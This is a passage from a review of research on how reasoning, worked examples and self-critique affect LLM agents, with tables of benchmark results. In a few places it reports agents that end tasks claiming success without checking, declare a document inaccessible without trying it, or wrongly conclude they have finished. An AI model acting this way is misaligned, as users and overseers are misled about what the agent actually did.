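| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Ten of the fifteen scores fell. Many of the changes could be noise, especially on the airline tasks, where three runs total only 150 conversations. The clearest drops were for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the retail tasks. The retail scores of GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, both reasoning models, moved in opposite directions.

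Li and colleagues argue that private thoughts can displace things the agent should tell the customer. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the tool, GPT-4o explained that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. When thinking was compulsory, GPT-4o left this out of its reply, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

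To test this explanation, they rewrote the agent's reply in failed conversations to include the missing information. The agent's first change to the database was then correct in 12% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6% when they only made the reply longer. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all. Instructing the agent to tell customers the relevant facts was more useful in practice, raising GPT-4o's overall success with compulsory thinking from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost level with its 57.8% without the tool.

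The results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues aren't directly comparable because they used different models. But Anthropic let the model decide when to think and showed it how to do so, whereas Li and colleagues required a thought even at steps where nothing had changed.

### Thinking in place of acting

An agent can also reason instead of taking an action that would give it new information. In the mug task, it can reason about which cabinet most likely holds a mug, but it has to open the cabinet to see whether a mug is inside.

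Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They found three patterns in software agents:

- The agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- It issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- It ends the task because it predicts success or failure, without checking.

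Cuadron and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 3,908 runs for overthinking, from 0 to 10. Claude scored the runs without being told which had succeeded, and its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models that scored higher for overthinking resolved fewer issues. This is only a correlation, and some agents may plan at length because they are already stuck.

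Long reasoning doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. OpenAI's o1 resolved 29.1% of issues at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort. When Cuadron and colleagues gave the high-effort version native function calling, it resolved 47.7% of issues, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. They doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, since it raised o1's score on a separate tool-use benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

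Cuadron and colleagues compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two families, one trained to reason and one not. In both families, the smaller models had higher overthinking scores. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to understand the environment and rely on their own reasoning instead.

That doesn't mean small models should avoid reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner assigns jobs to sub-agents that search the web, run code or read files. Every part used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose built-in reasoning could be switched on separately for the planner and the sub-agents. The system scored as follows on 165 GAIA questions.

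| Reasoning switched on for | GAIA score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 12.7% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% |
| Planner only | 23.0% |
| Both | 24.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the planner's reasoning. Across all five benchmarks, it cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 and added only 0.6 seconds per question. The sub-agents' reasoning added 6.1 seconds and did not reduce the number of steps. A likely reason is that the planner has new results to consider at every turn, while a sub-agent gets a short description of one job and responds once.

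Fewer tool calls can help or hurt. On a question about a video, the planner without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it found the answer in one web search. On other questions, reasoning led the planner to attempt a calculation itself when it should have run code, or to declare an online document inaccessible without trying to open it.

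### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Turning on built-in reasoning shows how much reasoning helps an agent when the rest of the harness stays the same. The result is not a scaffold effect, because the prompt doesn't change, only a model setting.

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without it on 200 tool-use tasks. Each task had about seven constraints, such as a limit on the number of tool calls or a required format for the answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved without breaking any constraint, averaged over three runs.

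| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 18.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 14.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2 | 16.5 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2 | 10.5 | +0.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0 | 14.8 | +4.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0 | 10.7 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5 | 9.0 | +2.5 |

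Most models improved a little. Models with lower starting scores gained somewhat more on average, but unlucky baseline runs could explain part of that difference. Ye and colleagues found that with reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes rewrote values that the prompt had specified, then changed correct values while trying to fix the error.

Setting reasoning to "off" may not fully disable it in every model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) notes that users can't disable reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still produced about 198 reasoning tokens per step on its low setting. If Gemini 3 Pro and o3 have similar limits, that could explain why their scores hardly changed.

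*ToolSearcher* (2026) found that built-in reasoning did not help three general-purpose models choose tools from a large collection. The paper suggests that the extra reasoning may have led their searches away from the functions they needed.

Żywot and colleagues give the cleanest comparison by size, testing two Qwen3 models with direct access to the same tools. The table shows their percentage scores with reasoning off and then on.

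| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | 15.2 → 21.8 | 20.6 → 23.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20.0 → 40.0 | 28.3 → 45.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.9 → 45.5 | 47.0 → 60.1 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step fact-finding) | 10.5 → 13.0 | 8.0 → 15.0 |
| HLE (expert academic questions) | 4.0 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 6.5 |

The smaller model gained more on GAIA and AIME, and the larger one gained more on the other three. Each benchmark has only 60 to 200 questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

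## Worked examples in the prompt

A demonstration in the prompt can show a model which commands an unfamiliar program accepts or how a user likes a job done. Built-in reasoning can replace an instruction to think, but it can't supply this information.

### What a demonstration conveys

When the task is to answer a single question, a demonstration is an example question with its answer. A prompt with several of these pairs is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. For an agent, a demonstration is a trajectory, the complete record of a run.

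Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, use trajectories in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write Python code to operate nine simulated apps. In one trajectory, the task is to find out how many playlists a user has on Spotify. As a question and answer, this example would contain only a number, which is no use for any other account. The trajectory instead begins with the agent listing Spotify's functions and reading the app's response. It continues through more thoughts, code and results, and ends with a call that submits the number and marks the task as complete. A model can learn several things from it:

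- **Output format:** each step has one thought and one piece of code.
- **Legal actions:** these functions exist, and this is how to call them.
- **Strategy:** look up an app's functions before using them.
- **A near-copy of the answer:** if the new task is to count albums, most of the code will work again.

Copying can also cause errors, because a trajectory contains details that apply only to the original run. Gupta and colleagues warn the model in their prompt that the email addresses, access tokens and variables in the example are no longer valid, though the functions still work the same way.

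Trajectories are also long, and the software sends them to the model again at every step. In AppWorld, each extra trajectory added around 100,000 tokens to the average task. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried a method that uses fewer tokens. After each thought, the software searches past trajectories for similar thoughts and shows the model up to two matching excerpts for its next step only. The excerpts generally helped and added few tokens, but whole trajectories helped more.

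Models are good at copying a worked example. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) showed models one episode of a game or control task and then had them play the identical episode. All of them did well except OpenAI's o1-mini. Examples can also help when they don't closely match the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), three Qwen3 models had to predict which node of a graph lies two steps to the right. Examples from graphs with different layouts still improved their accuracy.

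### Model size and the benefit of examples

Early evidence suggested that larger models gain more from examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared models of up to 175 billion parameters on 42 benchmarks. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. Larger models were more accurate with or without examples, but accuracy rose faster with size when the prompt included them.

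Larger models were also better at following examples that contradicted what they had learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that a model following them would get most test questions wrong. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly, which means they mostly ignored the reversed labels, while large models' accuracy fell well below 50%. Size wasn't the only factor, since even the largest GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the test with newer small models and concluded that small models still can't reverse their labels.

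Newer models show a different pattern when the examples are correct. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 12 open models on sorting 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics. The models include three sizes of Qwen3, all with built-in reasoning switched off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No examples | With examples | Change in log-odds |
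| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | +0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | −0.10 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the benefit shrinks on both scales as model size increases. All three models scored about the same with examples, and the smallest model with examples beat the largest without them. An 8-billion-parameter model can now use examples well, at least on a simple task, and the 32-billion-parameter model depends on them less.

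However, the baseline score doesn't fully predict the benefit. Nemotron 8B started at 51.0% and gained 26 points, while Gemma 3 12B started at 56.9% and gained only 2.5. The benefit also depends on the task. When the three Qwen3 models predicted the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, their scores changed by +9.7, −0.5 and +1.5 points, in order of size. Ovcharov had cut the legal examples to 300 characters each, which may have removed much of their value.

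Llama's loss on the news texts is only five questions and could be due to chance. Ovcharov suggests that Llama barely used the content of the examples. Random text of the same length changed the model's internal representations 79% as much as the real examples did.

### Losses in reasoning models

Some reasoning models do worse with examples. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on multiple-choice medical questions, with three runs for each prompt. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, adding five examples to the prompt clearly lowered its accuracy. On the other medical benchmarks, examples generally made no difference or lowered accuracy. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, improved on MedQA from 84.4% without examples to about 88% with them.

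Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused o1-preview, but didn't test this. The model also had very little room to improve, since it already answered 96.0% of the MedQA questions correctly without examples. Some of the questions it missed may have no correct answer, because an earlier review found wrong labels and missing information in the set.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that introduced the reasoning model of that name, also found that few-shot prompts lowered performance. Avoiding them has since become standard advice. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025), for instance, tells users to avoid examples because they worsen performance on complex tasks.

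*From Harm to Help* (2025) offers two explanations for such losses. When an example shares much of its wording with the question, a reasoning model may treat them as the same problem and copy steps that don't apply. At other times, the model fails to apply a useful idea from the example. The paper illustrates the copying with a question about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The model borrowed from its example the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. This is a poor illustration because the borrowed idea is right for this question. If the number uses each digit once, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18.

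Examples don't always hurt reasoning models. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30. The boundary between neighbouring levels is partly a matter of convention, so the examples probably gave the model information it couldn't have worked out by reasoning.

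None of these are agent tasks. The model answers once, and the question usually contains everything it needs. An agent in an unfamiliar app may have more to learn from an example.

### Agent experiments

There is little evidence on agents. Several experiments vary the number or relevance of demonstrations, and some include a smaller and a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. But none was designed to measure how the benefit changes with model size.

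Gupta and colleagues ran the most detailed test of relevance, using GPT-4o on 168 AppWorld tasks. The demonstrations were GPT-4o's own solutions to training tasks, except for one trajectory written by a person. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved consistently over repeated runs.

| Demonstrations | Solved | Solved consistently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 |
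| One written by a person, the same for every task | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| One chosen at random | 58.9 | 43.5 |
| The one most similar to the task | 64.0 | 57.1 |
| Two chosen to complement each other | 65.8 | 61.3 |

Most of the improvement in the success rate came from having any trajectory, while similarity mattered more for consistency. But in the ALFWorld tests by Bhambri and colleagues, examples from the wrong task reduced success to almost nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that Gupta and colleagues' prompt also explains the output format and how to look up functions, so the model doesn't depend on the example for everything. Demonstrations also helped on harder tasks involving apps that appeared in none of the trajectories.

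Switching from the fixed trajectory to two selected ones plus excerpts helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini (14.3 points) about as much as GPT-4o (15.2 points). This compares better examples with worse ones, so it doesn't show which model gains more from having examples at all.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had GPT-4o-mini build its own collection of examples. The agent started with 18 trajectories from people, played 3,500 ALFWorld training games and added its successful runs to the collection. At each decision, the software retrieved the six most similar examples. Success on new games rose from 73% with the original collection to 89% with the larger one. GPT-4o scored 88% with the original collection, so enlarging the collection helped about as much as switching to the stronger model. Sarukkai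 and colleagues didn't report GPT-4o's score with the larger collection, so it is unclear whether the stronger model benefits less.

Some saved runs made the agent worse. A run can succeed despite a bad decision, which the agent may then repeat in a later game. Choosing the examples that had most often led to success, and dropping weaker collections, raised the score to 93%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the best collection helped only slightly more than putting the examples in the prompt (gains of 23 and 20 points).

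More demonstrations aren't always better. Ruoss and colleagues gave models from 2024 up to 512 expert episodes of simple games and control tasks. The prompt didn't explain the rules, so the models had to work them out from the examples or from their own knowledge. In most cases, the number of examples made little difference:

- At chess, the models almost always lost to a very weak opponent, however many expert games they saw.
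- At tic-tac-toe, o1-mini and o1-preview improved steadily and reached expert level with 256 games in the prompt.
- When moving through a grid to a target, the Gemini models improved with more examples if the prompt gave positions as coordinates. If it showed the grid as text characters, most models got worse.
- When controlling a simulated running cheetah, most models improved with one example but got worse with more than two.

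The tic-tac-toe result comes from o1-preview, the same model that did worse with five examples on medical questions, so a general rule against giving examples to reasoning models seems too strong. In the grid and cheetah tasks, the extra examples mainly led to worse choices rather than illegal moves, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know why.

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. It converted YouTube tutorials into trajectories and gave the agents three relevant ones for each task in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 19.0% to 22.0%, o3 from 21.8% to 24.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest baseline, gained least in both points and log-odds, but the gains are so small that the order could be due to chance. Random tutorials left o3's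 score unchanged. Screenshots without the actions and reasoning didn't help any of the three models, so the benefit seems to come from the procedure rather than from seeing the program.

The gains were much larger in *UI-Mate* (2026), where a team at Tencent gave a 27-billion-parameter agent a demonstration of the same task it had to do. The software splits the demonstration into subtasks and shows the agent detailed steps only for the current one. On 33 long office tasks, complete success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 OSWorld tasks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. The team chose those 30 because the agent had failed them without a demonstration and a stronger agent could solve them, so the gain on typical tasks would probably be smaller. The team had also trained the agent to use demonstrations and to ignore them when they didn't match the screen. Even so, the agent did worse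 with a demonstration than without one on four of the 30 tasks.

One task in *UI-Mate* shows how a demonstration can help an agent use unfamiliar software. The agent had to set which bullet a character fires in a game built with the Godot editor. Without the demonstration, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character instead of the reusable template. The two operations look almost the same on screen, and the agent concluded that it had finished. The demonstration showed how to open and change the template. *UI-Mate* reports a similar improvement on ten mostly game-building tasks for Kimi K2.6, a stronger model with a trillion parameters. Even strong models can evidently benefit from examples with details that the instruction leaves out.

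## Self-critique without outside feedback

Unlike a demonstration, self-critique can't give the model information it doesn't have, but it can still help if mistakes are easier to notice than to avoid. Most tests of self-critique use single questions, so they measure how much a review can help with one step of an agent's work rather than with a whole run.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the best-known version of this scaffold. One model does all the work, using three different prompts.

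1. The model receives the task *x* and writes a draft, *y*₀.
2. A second prompt contains the task and the latest draft *y*ₜ, and the model writes feedback on it.
3. The software stops if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds.
4. Otherwise, a third prompt contains the task with all the drafts and feedback so far. The model writes a new draft, *y*ₜ₊₁, and the loop returns to step 2.

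In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The model's feedback is that this is slow and a formula would be better, and its revision computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 directly. The prompts contain examples of feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a fix. Specific feedback matters more for some tasks than others. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

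The table shows scores without Self-Refine and then with it.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
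| Mathematical word problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing text that uses 20–30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Some of these gains look larger than they are. The dialogue scores show how often judges preferred each of the two outputs, so each pair adds up to 100. GPT-4's 49-point gain means that judges preferred the refined reply about three times as often as the original, not that the share of successful replies rose by 49 points.

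GPT-4 gained the most on five of the seven tasks, which doesn't fit the view that scaffolds help weak models most. But on the task with given concepts, it also had the lowest score of the three models without the scaffold, so by that measure it was the weakest.

None of the models improved noticeably at mathematics. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed runs on mathematics and code. In 94% of them, the feedback misidentified the error's location or proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model failed to carry out good feedback.

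Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, could write a first draft but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when given correct feedback, it tended to repeat the draft or invent a conversation. Madaan and colleagues suggest this is because Vicuna was trained on conversations, so its size may not have been the only problem.

### Reasoning tasks and the signal to stop

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-critique on reasoning tasks where earlier work had reported large gains. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "told when right" column, the software had access to the correct answer and ended the loop as soon as the model gave it.

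| Model and test | First answer | Told when right | One round, not told | Two rounds, not told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

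Without the signal to stop, no model improved on any test. Some of the drops were small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test. But GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell by almost half after one round. The wrong options on this test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards another option.

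The gains reported for two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion (a reflection loop), came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. This rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one and gives it another attempt at every wrong answer. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing among the remaining options would improve the score. The rule also has little practical use, since a user who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model.

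Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy when they critiqued their own answers. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with each of these models, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined the Self-Refine task in which the model must use every concept in a list. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly tell the model to use all the concepts, though the feedback prompt asked it to find missing ones. When they added the instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 81.8% of the concepts without any critique, compared with the 67.0% reported with Self-Refine. Adding critique lowered coverage to 75.1%. At least on this task, Self-Refine's critique had mostly made up for the missing instruction.

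### When critique helps

Whether critique helps depends on how often the model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express this as a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first draft, *k* the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and *c* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Accuracy after critique is then

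*A*·*k* + (1 − *A*)·*c*

This is higher than *A* only if the repaired answers, (1 − *A*)·*c*, outnumber the spoiled ones, *A*·(1 − *k*). Rearranging gives a threshold for the accuracy of the first draft:

*A* < *c* / (*c* + 1 − *k*)

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones. The threshold is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. For every 100 tasks, critique has the following effect.

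| Right before critique | Spoiled | Repaired | Right after critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 57.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 2 | 87.5 |

The same critique therefore helps a model that is right half the time and hurts one that is right 90% of the time. This supports the common view that strong models benefit less, but only if *k* and *c* are the same for both models. If *k* rises enough with capacity, the stronger model can still gain. If a signal stops the critique when the answer is right, *k* is 1 and critique can't lower accuracy, whatever the model's initial accuracy.

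*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds. If *k* and *c* stay constant, accuracy moves towards the threshold from either side. In the example, the model that starts at 50% reaches 57.5% after one round and 63.1% after two, while the one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%. With more rounds, both end up near 80%. The formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds in tests of eight models. If critique lowers accuracy in the first round, more rounds won't reverse the loss unless *k* or *c* changes.

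### Measured rates by size and family

Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 11 models. Their prompt only repeated the question, so the repair rate includes wrong answers that the model corrected on a second attempt without any real critique. The table shows percentages on GSM8K, with thresholds calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Before | After | Right answers kept (*k*) | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Threshold |
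| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 95 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 82.4 | 82.3 | 99.1 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 14.5 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |

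In each of the three open families, the larger model kept more of its right answers, which raised its threshold. The repair rate depended more on family than on size. Both Llama models repaired nearly half of their errors, and both DeepSeek models repaired about one in twenty. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same threshold, but only GPT-4 Turbo started above it, and its accuracy fell.

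These patterns vary by task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the larger model repaired more errors in all three families, and Qwen2.5 72B improved from 65.5% to 75.9%. But with only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a high repair rate may just mean that the model changes its answers easily. The answer format can also matter. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one test of ambiguous sentences, models rarely changed multiple-choice answers in either direction, while open-ended answers left more room for both repairs and new errors.

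A review prompt that leads a model to keep more of its right answers usually leads it to repair fewer of its wrong ones, and vice versa. With Llama 3 8B, a prompt that encouraged confidence raised the average share of right answers kept from 90.9% to 96.2% but halved the repair rate, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that asked for criticism raised the repair rate to 48.7% but lowered the share of right answers kept to 67.8%. This tradeoff may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Yang and colleagues found a gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K when they only repeated the question, while Huang and colleagues found a slight loss when they asked the model to find problems.

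### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which weaker models correct a larger share of their errors. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and had them revise their wrong answers.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors | Repaired in one round | Repaired within three rounds |
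| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes, which should be easy to fix on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and a model that can't identify what went wrong may also misclassify the error.

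The one-round difference could be due to chance, since DeepSeek repaired five of only 30 errors, but the difference over three rounds is too large for that. However, each model had to repair a different set of errors, and the problems a 94% accurate model gets wrong are probably harder than those a 66% accurate one gets wrong. The three models also come from different developers. Because the test included only wrong answers, it didn't measure how many right answers the same revisions would have made wrong.

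Noticing an error and fixing it were only loosely related. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and Claude only 10%, yet they repaired similar shares. A model can apparently fix an error by solving the problem again. When Li had the models locate the faulty step before revising, the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude fell by about half. Li concludes that this step hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's reported rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%.

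Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave every model the same errors so that they were equally difficult across models. A wrong answer such as "1 + 1 = 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continued. The "blind spot", the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves from the user's message to the model's response, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. These models often failed to correct errors that appeared to be their own, even though they could correct the same errors in the user's message.

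Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows how often three Qwen3 models reached the right answer after an error in their own response, averaged over three sets of problems.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

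With reasoning off, accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size. A one-word scaffold made almost as much difference as built-in reasoning, but it had little left to add once reasoning was on.

The result may not carry over fully to a model's own mistakes. When Tsui moved errors that small models had made themselves to the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Most of these errors therefore probably came from a lack of knowledge, which changing the prompt can't fix. Self-Refine's critique step also differs from the condition in which the blind spot was largest, because it places the draft in a new prompt.

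### Gains from readable answers

A self-review can change a model's score without changing its answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) points out that scoring software marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the model's text. If the model restates the same correct answer in a readable form during the review, it appears to have corrected itself. The software can also mark a correct answer wrong because the review ran out of space before the model restated it.

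One study split the change in accuracy after self-review into two parts. The first comes from cases where the software could read the answers both before and after review, so any change in accuracy came from a change in the answer itself. The second comes from answers that became readable or unreadable. The main tests used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, with reasoning off, and a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion. When a meaningful share of first answers was unreadable, changes in readability generally affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did. Review appeared to do harm with prompts that often led to cut-off text and to help with better prompts for the same models and tasks, although the effect of real changes in the answers stayed small.

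In a further test, the researchers kept the models' existing reasoning and forced the models to end with a readable answer. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of review and the effect of changed answers. The remaining 29% could include some real corrections.

During review, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters had 16 to 21 times higher odds of changing an answer, or of making a right answer wrong, than the models with 4 to 12 billion, which hardly changed their answers. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed apparent gains of up to 27.5 points, but none of the gains came from changed answers. The samples for these two models were small and contained many unreadable first answers.

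Another option is to revise only the answers that the model seems unsure about. If the software sends a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones for review, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *A*)·*s*·*c* − *A*·*f*·(1 − *k*)

In the earlier example, the model that starts at 90% now benefits if wrong answers are more than 2.25 times as likely as right ones to go to review. The model's confidence must therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that the smallest models had many errors to fix, but their confidence was too unreliable to identify them. The larger models had more reliable confidence, but review changed too few of their answers to matter. Selective review came close to being worthwhile for only one combination of model and task, and its gain on new questions was negligible.

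### Training for self-correction

Prompts that get a model to correct more of its wrong answers tend to make it keep fewer of its right ones, so several groups have trained models to do both better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions paired with either a right or a wrong draft, teaching it to output the right answer in both cases. On GSM8K, revision raised this model's accuracy from 36.0% to 44.2%, but raised an ordinarily fine-tuned model's only from 39.3% to 40.3%. The training needs both kinds of draft. After training only on wrong drafts from BoolQ, the model changed nearly every answer, right or wrong.

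*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) explains why fine-tuning on examples of corrections often doesn't teach a model to correct itself well. The model either learns to fix the mistakes in its training data, which differ from the ones it makes after training, or learns to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged.

SCoRe trains a model on its own attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while penalising changes to the way the model writes its first one, so that it learns to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to *r*₂ − *r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers. This bonus becomes an equally large penalty if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Training uses the correct answers to compute these rewards, but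 the model gets no such feedback when tested.

The table compares methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Test and method | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
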